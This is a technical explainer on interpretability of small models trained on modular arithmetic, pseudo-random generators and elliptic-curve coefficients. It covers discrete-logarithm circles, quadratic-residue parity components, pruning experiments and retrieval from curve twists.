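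The two-layer model seems to rely on a method the team calls ratio matching. If the new pair (x, y) is a multiple c of a pair in an earlier example, the answer is c times that example's z. For instance, the rule with a = b = 6 produces the triple (4, 21, 5). The pair (8, 13) is twice (4, 21), since 42 leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 29, so the answer is 2 × 5 = 10. After a single example, the model was right only on multiples of that example's pair, as expected from ratio matching.

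Ratio matching fails when no earlier pair has the right ratio. The non-zero pairs have 30 possible ratios, so 31 random examples would cover only about 65% of new pairs. The four-layer model can also combine examples, so in principle it needs only two with different ratios. Combining them requires addition and multiplication, while ratio matching requires only multiplication and division.

### Multiplication as addition

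The powers of 27 modulo 29 are 27, 4, 21, 16, 26, 6 and so on. They pass through all 28 non-zero numbers before reaching 1 and starting again. The exponent at which a number appears is its discrete logarithm to base 27:

| Logarithm k | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number with logarithm k | 27 | 4 | 21 | 16 | 26 | 6 | 17 | 24 | 10 | 9 | 11 | 7 | 15 | 28 |
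| Number with logarithm k + 14 | 2 | 25 | 8 | 13 | 3 | 23 | 12 | 5 | 19 | 20 | 18 | 22 | 14 | 1 |

Multiplying two powers adds their exponents, so multiplying two numbers adds their logarithms. The sum wraps around at 28, because 27²⁸ leaves a remainder of 1. For example, 4 and 5 have logarithms 2 and 22, and their product, 20, has logarithm 24. In the ratio-matching example, doubling adds 15, the logarithm of 2, to every entry:

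| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier example | 4 | 21 | 5 |
| New triple | 8 | 13 | 10 |
| Logarithms in the earlier example | 2 | 3 | 22 |
| Logarithms in the new triple | 17 | 18 | 9 |

(The last entry is 22 + 15 = 37, which is 9 modulo 28.)

If a model places the numbers on a circle in order of their logarithms, multiplying by c rotates every number by the same angle. The model can then multiply numbers using the same rotations that a model of modular addition uses to add them.

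The family of rules is another reason to expect this order rather than the usual one. Replacing x by cx and a by a/c leaves z unchanged, so rescaling x turns one rule of the family into another. Adding 1 to x, however, adds a to z, and ax + by + a isn't in the family unless a is 0. By the symmetry argument given earlier for PCA and waves, we would expect the similarity of two numbers to depend on their ratio, and therefore on the difference between their logarithms. If so, the matrix of similarities is circulant when the numbers are in logarithmic order, and its components are Fourier pairs in the logarithm.

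### The circle of circles

*Learning to grok* applied PCA to outputs from the scan described earlier, in which only the last pair of numbers changes. Each row of the matrix joined one head's outputs at x and y for one of the 841 possible pairs, so the matrix had 841 rows and 2 × 512 = 1,024 columns.

The clearest picture came from a first-layer head that attends only to the current token and the two before it. The team labelled each point in the plane of PC1 and PC2 with the logarithms of x and y. The points form 28 small circles of 28 points each, whose centres lie on a larger circle. x determines which small circle a point is on, and y determines its place on that circle.

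A simplified calculation shows where this shape could come from. When the model processes x it hasn't yet read y, so the head's output there depends only on x. At the next token, the head can draw on both. Let u(n) be the position of n on a circle, and suppose that the head attends equally to its three tokens. Apart from constants and an overall scale, the joined row is then

(u(x), u(x) + u(y))

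PCA over all the pairs gives these scores:

| Components | Scores | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|
| PC1 and PC2 | 1.38 u(x) + 0.85 u(y) | 87% |
| PC3 and PC4 | 0.33 u(x) − 0.53 u(y) | 13% |

The first row of the table is a circle of circles, the same nested form as the clusters in the multiplication model. Here x controls the larger circle because it contributes to both halves of the joined vector. In the plane of PC3 and PC4, y would control the larger circle. The real head is more complicated, since its first two components explain only about 40% of the variance.

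Nested circles can overlap too much to look like separate clusters. If 28 small circles are centred at evenly spaced points on a large circle, neighbouring centres are 0.22 of the large radius apart, so the small circles overlap unless their radius is below 11% of the large one. In the calculation above, it is 62% of the large one. Without the logarithm labels, a reader might see only a dense ring of points.

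Zero has no logarithm, because no power of 27 is a multiple of 29. The published plots label it 0 anyway, and give the number 1 the label 28. The team found 0 at the centre of the circles. If multiplication acts as a rotation, 0 has to be there, because c × 0 is always 0 and the centre is the only point that a rotation doesn't move. The pairs (x, 0) then lie at the centres of the small circles, and the pairs (0, y) form one more small circle in the middle of the plot.

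A circle in the logarithm is also harder to dismiss as a bent number line than a circle of ordinary digits, because ordering the numbers by size would not put 4, 21 and 16 next to each other. Any of 12 numbers could serve as the base, and each gives a different order. But changing the base only renumbers the frequencies, so the team had few orders to choose from compared with the number of ways to arrange 28 points.

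### What the controls show

As a first control, the team changed the rule and the number of examples before the last pair, and the circle of circles in the first layer stayed the same. In the second layer, the team examined a head that attends to both earlier examples and the current one. Its output also forms circles in the logarithm, but their arrangement depends on the rule and on the position in the prompt. The team takes this as a sign that the head has information about the current task.

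The stability of the first-layer pattern is less informative than it sounds. This head attends only to the current pair and the one or two tokens just before it, and those preceding tokens stay the same throughout a scan. A different rule can change the preceding z, but this change mostly shifts every vector by the same amount, and centring removes the shift. Any head with this attention pattern would therefore be nearly independent of the rule, regardless of how the head arranged the numbers. The contrast with the second layer mainly shows where information from earlier examples enters.

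The second control compared models trained on different numbers of rules. The model with clear circles was trained on 512 rules and could solve new ones. Two-layer models trained on 256 and 128 rules could not, and their attention patterns were patchy and their circles misshapen. This links the circles to generalisation, but the comparison covers too few models to establish whether one causes the other. The team did not ablate the circular heads, and only surmised that any model solving such tasks from examples needs similar heads.

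The four-layer model offers some support for that guess. It has a similar head in its second layer, but there the points go round the circle twice as the logarithm runs from 1 to 28. Numbers whose logarithms differ by 14 therefore share a point, and other components would have to distinguish them. These numbers are x and 29 − x, the two in each column of the table of logarithms, because 27¹⁴ ≡ −1 (mod 29).

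### Even logarithms are squares

In the two-layer models, the logarithm is already visible in the embeddings. In the first three principal components, the numbers with even logarithms form a circle in one plane, and those with odd logarithms form a circle in another. Zero lies between the two planes. The published plots show this for two random seeds. The four-layer model's embeddings show no such structure, so its circles must form later.

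The logarithm of a non-zero x is even exactly when x is a square modulo 29, meaning that some whole number squared leaves remainder x when divided by 29. This is unrelated to whether x itself is even. If x has an even logarithm 2m, it is the square of 27ᵐ. Conversely, squaring any non-zero number doubles its logarithm, and the result stays even after wrapping around at 28.

Euler's criterion, a result from the eighteenth century, tests for squares without finding a root. For a prime p above 2 and a number x that p doesn't divide, raising x to the power (p − 1)/2 gives 1 modulo p if x is a square and −1 if it isn't. With p = 29 and x = 27ᵏ, this becomes

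x¹⁴ = (27¹⁴)ᵏ = (−1)ᵏ modulo 29

which is the parity vector of the logarithm. Five small numbers confirm it:

| x | Logarithm | x¹⁴ modulo 29 | Square root |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 2, since 2² = 4 |
| 5 | 22 | 1 | 11, since 11² = 121 = 4 × 29 + 5 |
| 6 | 6 | 1 | 8, since 8² = 64 = 2 × 29 + 6 |
| 2 | 15 | −1 | none |
| 3 | 19 | −1 | none |

The even group contains the odd number 5 as well as 4 and 6, and the odd group contains the even number 2 as well as 3. The grouping also fits multiplication, since 2 and 3 are non-squares and their product, 6, is a square, just as two odd logarithms add up to an even one.

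The Legendre symbol is the standard function for this property in number theory. It is +1 for non-zero squares, −1 for non-squares and 0 for 0, which matches the two planes and the position of 0 between them. The choice of base doesn't affect parity, because changing the base multiplies every logarithm by an odd number.

A search for familiar features would miss this component. Of the 14 non-zero squares modulo 29, seven are even and seven are odd, so the correlation with ordinary parity is zero. The squares and the non-squares have the same average, 14.5, so the correlation with size is also zero. Each of the 14 ordinary Fourier frequencies modulo 29 accounts for only about 7% of the variance, because a classical result on Gauss sums implies that the Legendre symbol spreads its variance equally over them.

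The team wrote that they did not yet know why the model splits the logarithms into even and odd groups. These groups are the squares and non-squares, which identifies the feature but doesn't explain what the model does with it. The circulant argument allows for a separate parity component, since 28 is even, but it doesn't predict that this component will be among the largest.

The model might use the parity component in ratio matching. If a new pair is c times an earlier pair, multiplying by c has changed the group of both x and y or of neither. Checking this would rule out about half of the false matches. *Learning to grok* does not test this idea, for example by replacing a number's coordinate along the parity component with that of a number from the other group.

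### Models that only multiply

The rules above mix multiplication with addition, and no single circle suits both. Models that only multiply give a cleaner test of the logarithm. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024), by the same four researchers, gives exact weights for such a network with one hidden layer. Each hidden neuron computes cosines of the inputs' logarithms, and a separate neuron handles zero. The researchers then trained a network with 500 neurons to multiply modulo 97. When they reordered its weights by logarithm, the neurons were periodic, much like the constructed ones.

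The same order appears without a neural network or gradient descent. In *Emergence in non-neural models*, Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024) used kernel machines, which predict the output for a new input from its similarity to the training examples. Their algorithm repeatedly measured which input directions affected the predictions most and gave those directions more weight. For addition modulo 61, the resulting matrix of weights had the diagonal stripes of a circulant matrix. For multiplication, the stripes appeared only after they reordered the matrix's rows and columns by logarithm.

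Mallinar and colleagues also tested whether such a structure is enough to solve the task. They transformed the inputs with random matrices that were circulant in the logarithm. Ordinary kernel machines, which can't adjust their features, could then learn multiplication. Small neural networks given the transformed inputs reached perfect test accuracy within several hundred epochs, while networks given the original inputs had not reached it after 3,000.

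Their matrices also suggest that PCA on a single input can miss a circular code that shows up only in how the two inputs relate. The stripes were in the blocks that relate the first input to the second. Within the block for a single input, every number was equally similar to every other, so all the components have the same variance and PCA finds no leading direction. Joining the outputs at x and y, as in the circle-of-circles analysis, is one way to keep the relation between the inputs in the data.

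### The Discrete-Log Clock

In Nguyen's one-layer transformer for multiplication modulo 113, by contrast, a few frequencies stand out in the embeddings themselves. Nguyen published the analysis in June 2026 and named the mechanism the Discrete-Log Clock, after the "clock" that earlier researchers found in models of modular addition. The model trained on 30% of the 12,544 pairs of non-zero numbers. It memorised those training pairs within about 500 epochs, but began to get unseen pairs right only between epochs 9,000 and 14,000.

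The hidden neurons follow the logarithm, as the embeddings do. Nguyen found that 496 of the 512 neurons have more than 85% of their Fourier energy at one frequency of the logarithm. None of them has that much at one ordinary frequency.

Gauss sums show that, modulo a prime, a Fourier pair in the logarithm spreads its variance evenly over all the ordinary frequencies. A model that uses only four logarithmic frequencies can therefore appear to use every ordinary frequency. Nguyen argues that this is why earlier studies reported dense spectra in multiplication models. Nguyen wrongly includes *Grokking Modular Polynomials* among the studies that looked only at the ordinary order, since that paper had reordered the weights by logarithm two years earlier. Nguyen's contribution is to show the logarithmic pattern in a trained transformer with ordinary ReLU neurons.

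In the proposed mechanism, the model adds the logarithms of a and b by rotation and then compares the result with the logarithm of each possible answer c. If the two differ by Δ, the logit of c is approximately

Σₖ Aₖ cos(2πkΔ/112)

where k runs over the strong frequencies, here 2, 8, 47 and 56, and Aₖ is the strength of each. Every cosine equals 1 for the correct answer. If the four strengths were equal, the correct answer would score 4 and the closest wrong ones 3.13. Those are off by 2 in the logarithm, so they are the correct answer multiplied or divided by 9, since the base is 3. Frequency 47 is essential here. The other three are even and give the same value to logarithms 56 apart, so without 47 the model could not tell x from 113 − x. This calculation follows from the formula, and Nguyen did not test it by ablating individual frequencies.

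Frequency 56 is half of 112, so it again encodes the parity of the logarithm, which separates the squares modulo 113 from the non-squares. The same feature has appeared in two transformers with different tasks and different primes. That could be a coincidence, because four frequencies picked at random from the 56 available would include this one about 7% of the time.

Nguyen repeated the analysis for ten primes from 59 to 113 and found between four and seven strong frequencies each time. Nguyen calls the mechanism universal, but only about 80% of the seeds at 113 produced it, so the word is too strong. Counting how often the square test is among the strong frequencies across these runs would show whether training favours it.

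## Parity and remainders in models of pseudo-random numbers and elliptic curves

Leading components can encode remainders even when the training data doesn't include labels for them. In *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to continue sequences of pseudo-random numbers. In *Learning Euler Factors of Elliptic Curves*, Babei, Charton and colleagues (2025) trained them to fill in a missing coefficient of an elliptic curve. Both represented each number, or its absolute value, as an arbitrary token, with nothing to mark 7 as odd or 12 as a multiple of 4. In both cases, PCA of the embeddings separates even numbers from odd ones.

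### Why low binary digits repeat soonest

A linear congruential generator is an old and fast way to produce numbers that look random. It starts from some number x₀ and repeats one rule:

xₜ₊₁ = (axₜ + c) mod m

With m = 16, a = 5 and c = 3, starting from 0 gives a sequence that visits all 16 numbers before it returns to 0. Its first ten terms are:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
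|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 0 | 3 | 2 | 13 | 4 | 7 | 6 | 1 | 8 | 11 |
| Modulo 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Modulo 4 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Modulo 8 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 7 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

The numbers look irregular, but their parity alternates and their remainders modulo 4 repeat every four steps. This happens because carries in binary arithmetic only move left, so higher digits never affect lower ones. The remainder of xₜ₊₁ modulo 4 therefore depends only on that of xₜ, so the two lowest digits form a generator with only four states, which must repeat within four steps. In general, the lowest k digits repeat every 2ᵏ steps. With m = 2048 = 2¹¹, the lowest digit has a period of 2 and the eleventh has a period of 2048.

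These periods hold for generators that visit every number. When the modulus is a power of two, this requires c to be odd and a − 1 to be divisible by 4. Tao and colleagues tested their models only on such generators.

A predictor can use the periods without knowing a or c. The next number has the same lowest k binary digits as the number 2ᵏ steps before it, and the digit just above those is always flipped. In the table, the numbers at steps 1 and 9 are 3 (0011) and 11 (1011), which agree in the lowest three digits and differ in the fourth.

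### Embeddings sorted by shared digits

With m fixed at 2048, a one-layer, one-head transformer learned to predict sequences whose a and c it had never seen. Its accuracy jumped each time the position in the sequence reached a power of two. The head attended most strongly to the position 2ᵏ steps back, for the largest k that the sequence so far allowed. When Tao and colleagues masked every position except the most strongly attended one, the model still predicted the lowest k digits correctly but could no longer predict the higher ones.

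PC1 of this model's 2,048 embeddings corresponds to parity, and PC2 and PC3 together sort the numbers into four clusters by their remainder modulo 4. Tao and colleagues also found that numbers 2ᵏ apart had similar embeddings and that the similarity increased with k, so numbers that shared more low binary digits had more similar embeddings.

The order of the components follows from this pattern if similarity depends on nothing else. The matrix of similarities is then circulant, as in the earlier argument about waves, and its components are waves. Let wᵢ be the extra similarity that two numbers gain by sharing their i-th lowest digit as well as all the digits below it. The formula for the eigenvalues gives:

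| Waves | Number of components | Eigenvalue of each |
|---|---|---|
| Parity (period 2) | 1 | 2048 (w₁/2 + w₂/4 + w₃/8 + …) |
| Period 4 | 2 | 2048 (w₂/4 + w₃/8 + …) |
| Period 8 | 4 | 2048 (w₃/8 + …) |

Each row has one term fewer than the row above it, so if every shared digit adds some similarity, parity must be PC1 and the period-4 pair must be PC2 and PC3. If every digit added the same amount, parity would have about twice the variance of PC2 but only about a tenth of the total. The ranking restates the pattern of similarities, so it isn't additional evidence about the model.

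The way the model produces its answers may explain the pattern. Tao and colleagues used the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. Early in a sequence, the model may be able to infer only that the next number leaves remainder 3 modulo 4. It should then give the same score to all 512 numbers with that remainder. This is easy if their embeddings share a direction, because a final vector along that direction raises all 512 scores together. Tao and colleagues did not test this explanation.

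After the head has gathered the earlier numbers, neurons in the MLP respond periodically to the number that the model is about to predict.

### Heads for different primes

The task is harder if m also changes from one sequence to the next, because the useful digits depend on m. For m = 2352 = 2⁴ × 3 × 7², remainders modulo 16, 3 and 49 take the place of binary digits, so 1000 becomes (8, 1, 20). These remainders are written in base 2, 3 and 7 respectively, and again the low digits repeat soonest. Models needed at least three layers to handle unseen values of m well.

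Tao and colleagues examined a four-layer model trained on 128 values of m, which did not include 1800, 2048 or 2352. In its embeddings, the numbers form an ordered semicircle along PC1, parity has dropped to PC2, and PC3 reflects the remainder modulo 3. Tao and colleagues suggest that the semicircle can't close into a circle because the number at which the sequence wraps round to 0 changes with m. They attribute the focus on 2 and 3 to how often these primes divide the training moduli.

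Different first-layer heads represent remainders for different moduli. Tao and colleagues isolated one head at a time by zeroing the others, fed in sequences starting with every possible number, and ran PCA on the head's output at the first position. The first two components grouped the numbers by remainder modulo 14 for one head, modulo 4 for another and modulo 3 for a third. Two more heads responded to remainders modulo 5.

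At the first position, a head in this kind of model can attend only to that position, so its output is the first number's vector transformed by the head's value and output matrices. These plots show which features of the embedding each head passes on, and they can't depend on a or c, since neither has affected the sequence yet. The groupings also appeared at later positions, where a head could have mixed in information from other numbers.

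To see whether the model needed the heads, Tao and colleagues pruned them one at a time and measured the accuracy of each digit:

| Modulus | Pruned head groups numbers | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 2352 = 2⁴ × 3 × 7² | modulo 14 | The base-7 digits were lost; the base-2 and base-3 digits suffered but stayed above chance |
| 2048 = 2¹¹ | modulo 4 | Every digit was lost |
| 1800 = 2³ × 3² × 5² | modulo 3 | The base-3 digits fell sharply; the base-2 and base-5 digits changed little |

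The first and third rows are good evidence of specialisation, because the damage falls mainly on the digits expected from the plot. The second row is weaker evidence, because all eleven digits of a number modulo 2048 are binary. A head that handled only powers of 2 would therefore give the same result as a head that the whole model relied on.

Further pruning at m = 2048 provides a little more evidence. Removing the modulo-3 head, which should be irrelevant there, made predictions only slightly worse for most digits and improved a few early in the sequence. Removing the modulo-14 head reduced accuracy considerably but not completely, which makes sense because 14 is even. Removing an arbitrary head is therefore not enough to destroy accuracy on every digit.

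The pruning method makes the result harder to interpret. Tao and colleagues wanted to avoid the damage that zeroing can do, so they replaced every coordinate of the head's output with the same number, its overall average. But layer normalisation subtracts the average of a vector's coordinates, so adding a constant to all of them doesn't affect later blocks. If the model normalises its vectors before each block, as GPT-2 does, this pruning has the same effect as zeroing. Some of the damage might then come from losing the head's average output vector, which carries no information about remainders.

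One first-layer head showed no strong grouping by remainder. It attended to the largest numbers so far, which give a lower bound on the modulus m. Tao and colleagues replaced its output with the output from a sequence that had the same a and c but a modulus of 1024 instead of 2048. The model then often predicted numbers below 1024, and patching other heads never had this effect. Using PCA only to look for remainders would have missed this head, although the model needs some estimate of m to determine which remainders matter.

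### When PC1 counts zeros

Permuted congruential generators, a family that includes NumPy's default generator, keep a linear congruential sequence as their internal state and output a scrambled version of part of it. This hides most of the digits that make linear congruential generators easy to predict. In *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers* (October 2025), Tao and Barkeshli repeated the analysis of embeddings on these generators and found a different leading component.

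Their main example has a 16-bit state and an 8-bit output. The generator combines the upper and lower halves of the state, then rotates the resulting eight bits by an amount that depends on the top three bits of the state. Bits that leave at the right-hand end return at the left. For example, rotating 23 one place at a time gives:

| Places rotated | Bits | Number | Parity | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
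| 0 | 00010111 | 23 | odd | 4 |
| 1 | 10001011 | 139 | odd | 4 |
| 2 | 11000101 | 197 | odd | 4 |
| 3 | 11100010 | 226 | even | 4 |

Rotating a number's bits can change its parity, but never how many of the bits are 0. In the trained model, PC1 of the embeddings follows the number of zero bits, and PC2 follows the number of runs of zeros. PC3 is the number of 1s in even-numbered places minus the number in odd-numbered places. Rotating by one place swaps the even and odd places and reverses the sign of PC3, so for most numbers PC3 tracks whether a rotation is by an even or odd number of places.

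A researcher who expected ordinary parity could easily mistake PC1 for a noisy parity component, when it is a clean component for something else. Over the 256 possible outputs, the lowest bit has a correlation of 0.35 with the total number of 1s because it is one of the eight bits in that total. PC1 also holds only 5.1% of the variance, and the first four components together hold about 15%, so most of the structure lies outside the plot.

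The even/odd split returned when Tao and Barkeshli trained one model on several types of generator together. The embeddings formed one broad band of even numbers and another of odd numbers, and PC2 roughly ordered the numbers by how many 1s they have in binary. Some of these generators don't rotate their output. One outputs the top half of its state, so its lowest output bit still repeats sooner than the higher bits, which may be why parity became useful again. The leading components changed with the generators, although the tokens were the same 256 numbers.

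### Counting points on an elliptic curve

The second case comes from number theory. An elliptic curve has an equation of the form

y² = x³ + Ax + B

where A and B are fixed rational numbers. For a prime p, one can count the pairs of remainders (x, y) that satisfy the equation modulo p, and add one for an extra "point at infinity". If the total is Nₚ, the coefficient aₚ, also called the Frobenius trace, is

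aₚ = p + 1 − Nₚ

It measures how far the count differs from p + 1. For y² = x³ + x + 1 and p = 5, the right-hand side takes these values:

| x | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x³ + x + 1 modulo 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Solutions for y | 1, 4 | none | 1, 4 | 1, 4 | 2, 3 |

There are eight pairs and the point at infinity, so a₅ = 6 − 9 = −3.

When p is odd, p + 1 is even, so aₚ is odd exactly when the number of points Nₚ is odd. Solutions with y ≠ 0 come in pairs, (x, y) and (x, −y), so they don't affect the parity of Nₚ. That leaves the point at infinity and the solutions with y = 0, which correspond to the roots of the cubic x³ + Ax + B modulo p. At all but finitely many primes, this cubic has no repeated roots, and it then has 0, 1 or 3 roots, since two roots always force a third. So aₚ is odd when the cubic has no root modulo p, and even when it has one or three. The cubic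 in the table never takes the value 0, which agrees with a₅ = −3 being odd.

For a large p, about a third of cubics have no root modulo p, so aₚ should be even for about two thirds of curves. In the data that Babei and colleagues used, a₉₇ was even for 72.62% of curves. Curves whose cubic has a rational root probably account for much of the excess, because that root gives a root modulo p and makes aₚ even at every odd prime where the curve has good reduction.

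The argument fails for p = 2, where y and −y are the same. In *Decision Trees, Frobenius Traces, and Weierstrass Coefficients of Elliptic Curves*, Banwait, Huang and colleagues (2026) proved that the parity of a₂ equals the coefficient of xy in a standard form of the curve's equation. They found the rule with decision trees, which recovered it perfectly from a₂. Without a₂, the trees were right only 51% of the time using primes below 100 and 62% using primes below 10,000, compared with about 50% for guessing.

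### The even/odd split

Babei and colleagues trained a transformer to predict one coefficient aₚ of an elliptic curve from the coefficients at the other 24 primes below 100. They encoded each coefficient as two tokens, its sign and its absolute value. By Hasse's theorem, aₚ is at most 2√p in absolute value, so a₉₇ lies between −19 and 19. After training on about 3.5 million sets of coefficients, the model predicted a₉₇ correctly 49% of the time, compared with 8% for always choosing the most common value.

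Babei and colleagues trained three models on exact values to predict a₂, a₃ and a₉₇. In all three, even and odd numbers separate clearly in a PCA plot of the embeddings for the numbers 0 to 19. This is very unlikely to be a coincidence, because if the 20 points lay at random in the plane, the chance that some straight line would separate the ten even numbers from the ten odd ones would be at most 0.2%.

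In the models for a₃ and a₉₇, the even numbers also split into multiples of 4 and the rest. The input encoding helps explain why the even numbers split this way. The token 3 stands for both 3 and −3, which leave remainders 3 and 1 modulo 4, so an odd token doesn't determine a remainder modulo 4. An even token does, because changing the sign of an even number doesn't change that remainder.

Babei and colleagues trained a second kind of model for a₂, with a separate decoder layer that produces the answer. They ran PCA on the decoder's hidden states as it processed curves with small conductors. The conductor is a whole number that measures a curve's complexity. The states separate by the remainder of a₂ modulo 2 and modulo 4, and PC2 also partly separates positive from negative values.

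This plot is closer to the model's output than the embeddings are, but the separation is less surprising. To predict the five possible answers, from −2 to 2, a model has to separate them somewhere before its output. If the five clusters lay at the corners of a pentagon in random order, a straight line could separate −1 and 1 from the even values half the time. Most of the plotted curves were probably also in the training data, so the clusters may partly reflect memorised answers.

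### Is parity an intermediate step?

To compare how well the model predicts different properties of the missing coefficient, Babei and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for chance. They took the exact predictions, reduced them modulo 2, 3 or 4, and scored them again:

| Coefficient | Exact value | Modulo 2 | Modulo 3 | Modulo 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
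| a₂ | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| a₃ | 0.52 | 0.78 | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| a₉₇ | 0.47 | 0.80 | 0.47 | 0.65 |

The model predicts parity much better than the exact value. Babei and colleagues infer that it predicts parity as an intermediate step toward the exact value. They also note that models trained to predict only parity, which were right about 94% of the time at most primes, had very similar embeddings.

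The behaviour and the geometry agree, but both have another possible explanation. Suppose a model always found the absolute value of a₉₇ but chose its sign at random. It would always get the parity right. It would get the remainder modulo 4 right for every even value and half of the odd ones, and the remainder modulo 3 right for every multiple of 3 and half of the other values. Its scores would be about 0.5 for the exact value, 1 for parity, 0.5 modulo 3 and 0.8 modulo 4. The real scores follow the same order, including the near tie between the exact value and the remainder modulo 3, and the real model often gets the sign wrong.

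But sign errors can't account for everything. The model scored 0.63 on the absolute value of a₉₇. If its only information about parity came from the absolute value, its parity score would also be about 0.63. Its actual parity score was 0.80, so it often gets the parity right even when it gets the absolute value wrong.

That still doesn't establish that the model works out parity first. It could instead narrow the answer down to a few candidates that mostly share a parity. The embeddings can't settle this because they show how the model represents its input coefficients, and the inference is about the coefficient it predicts. Babei and colleagues did not ablate or patch the parity component, so we don't know whether the exact prediction depends on it.

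### Retrieving answers from related curves

Later work found a simpler source for much of the model's success. Multiplying the left-hand side of a curve's equation by a number d gives a related curve, called a quadratic twist:

dy² = x³ + Ax + B

If d is a square modulo p, the twist has the same number of points. If d isn't a square, each x that had two solutions now has none, and each x that had none now has two, so aₚ changes sign. Except at a few primes, twists therefore have the same absolute value of aₚ, and so the same parity. Huang (2026), a co-author of the original paper, suggested in a March 2026 talk, *From Explicit Algorithm Extraction to Sparse Search*, that memorised twists might explain both the confusion over signs and the apparent reliance on parity.

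Babei, Shah and Kebe (2026), in *Twist Class Redundancy Drives the Prediction of Traces of Frobenius of Elliptic Curves*, tested how well retrieval works without a neural network. Their program looks for twists of the test curve in the training data, takes the absolute value of the missing coefficient from them, and chooses the sign by comparing sign patterns. It scored 0.79 on a₉₇, while they report 0.51 for the transformer and the original paper reported 0.47. The program works almost as well when it identifies twists only by the absolute values of the coefficients at the eight largest primes, which were also in the transformer's input.

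One of the original experiments fits this explanation. When Babei, Charton and colleagues withheld three inputs from a model that predicted the parity of a₉₇, the score was lowest (0.77) without the primes 79, 83 and 89 and highest (0.83) without 2, 3 and 5. The later study found that coefficients at large primes identify a curve's twists much better than those at small primes.

Babei, Shah and Kebe then tested the original transformers on curves that had no twists in the training data. For a₉₇ this left 2,031 curves, on which the scores fell to 0.02 for the exact value, 0.29 modulo 2, 0.05 modulo 3 and 0.14 modulo 4, all still above chance. Scores for the a₂ and a₃ models fell similarly, and parity again had the highest score.

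This result weakens the claim that the model derives exact values from parity, since without twists it can hardly predict exact values. But it strengthens the case that the model has learned something about parity itself. The parity score of 0.29 can't come from predicting the absolute value when the exact value scores 0.02, unless the model predicted the absolute value correctly and almost always got the sign wrong.

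The transformer may have learned something quite simple. If the cubic has a rational root, nearly all of the curve's coefficients are even, and the missing one will be even too. The main exceptions are at primes where the curve behaves abnormally, and there an odd coefficient can only be 1 or −1. Suppose a predictor outputs "odd" whenever one of the given coefficients is odd and isn't 1 or −1, and "even" otherwise. Given the share of even a₉₇ in the data, and assuming that the remaining cubics have no root at a third of primes, it would score about 0.29. The match with the transformer's score may be a coincidence, but a score of this size doesn't require detailed information about the curve. Curves that aren't twists can also have the same pattern of parities. The 3.6 million classes of curves in the full data set have only about 0.7 million different patterns at primes below 100, so excluding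 twists doesn't rule out retrieval of parity.

A transformer need not rely on retrieval with this kind of input. Konda (2026), in *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, trained a two-layer transformer on similar coefficients to predict whether a curve's rank is 0 or 1, which indicates whether it has finitely or infinitely many rational points. The model was right on 98.9% of test curves with no close relatives in the training data and 99.7% of those with exact duplicates in it. Looking up the ranks of twists was only 50.4% accurate, because twists often have different ranks. The inputs to several important neurons closely followed a weighted sum of coefficients that number theorists use to estimate rank.

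For predicting missing coefficients, Babei, Shah and Kebe have published a data set with only one curve from each family of twists. If a model trained on it still separated even from odd numbers in its embeddings, memorising twists could not explain the separation.

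## Why MLP outputs are harder to summarise in a few components

Most of the components described so far come from embeddings, attention outputs or the residual stream. PCA on an MLP's output alone usually gives a less tidy picture. For its two-layer model of modular arithmetic, *Learning to grok* reports how much variance the top four components hold:

| Output | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
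| One selected head | about 60% | about 40% |
| Whole attention block | about 50% | about 30% |
| MLP | about 10% | about 12% |

The source caption for the last two rows loosely describes the modules as contributing to the components. The caption for the single heads gives the components' share of the variance, and the other figures almost certainly mean the same thing.

The first four principal components of the MLP outputs hold about a tenth of the variance. If the variance were spread evenly across the 512 dimensions of this model's residual stream, four components would hold less than 1%. The MLP outputs therefore do have leading directions, but a plot of those directions leaves out most of the variation.

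### Averaging and thresholds

The likely cause is that attention and MLP blocks compute different things. An attention head applies a linear map to the vectors it reads and outputs weighted averages of the results. *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking* (2026) shows that, as a result, a head's outputs span as many dimensions as its input or as the head is wide, whichever is smaller, for almost every input.

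A second limit applies to the attention output when the inputs are pairs (x, y) of numbers modulo 29. If the attention weights are fixed, the output is a vector that depends on x plus one that depends on y. After centring, each part spans at most 28 dimensions, so the total is at most 56. An arbitrary function of the 841 pairs could span 840 dimensions, and an MLP's output can span as many of these as the width of the residual stream allows.

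A circle shows how quickly an MLP can use up the extra room. Take points spaced evenly around a circle, so that two components hold all the variance. Feed them to many hidden neurons, each of which outputs

max(0, cos(θ − φ) − 0.8)

where θ is the angle of the point and φ is the neuron's preferred angle. Each neuron is active for about a fifth of the circle. If the preferred angles are also evenly spaced, the components of the activations are Fourier pairs in θ. The first four pairs hold 38%, 29%, 19% and 9% of the variance, so it now takes eight components to hold 95%. Without the threshold of 0.8, the first pair alone would hold 84%. The matrix that maps the neurons back to the stream can't add dimensions, although it can drop some.

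The contrast is weaker when the attention weights depend on the input. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes a one-layer transformer trained to add modulo 23 by generating images of letters that stood for numbers. The attention weights and the values each contained waves in a single operand. The vector entering the MLP's nonlinear step consisted mostly of products of two waves, such as cos(wa) sin(wb). Only a linear map lies between attention and that step, so attention must have formed the products by multiplying values by weights that varied with the input.

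In small transformers trained on walks across a grid, the MLP replaced a simple description of the past with one closer to the prediction. In the 36 models of *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026), a linear readout recovered the walker's average displacement per step well from the residual stream after attention, but less well after the MLP. A different quantity, which the paper calls the effective field, was almost perfectly readable after the MLP.

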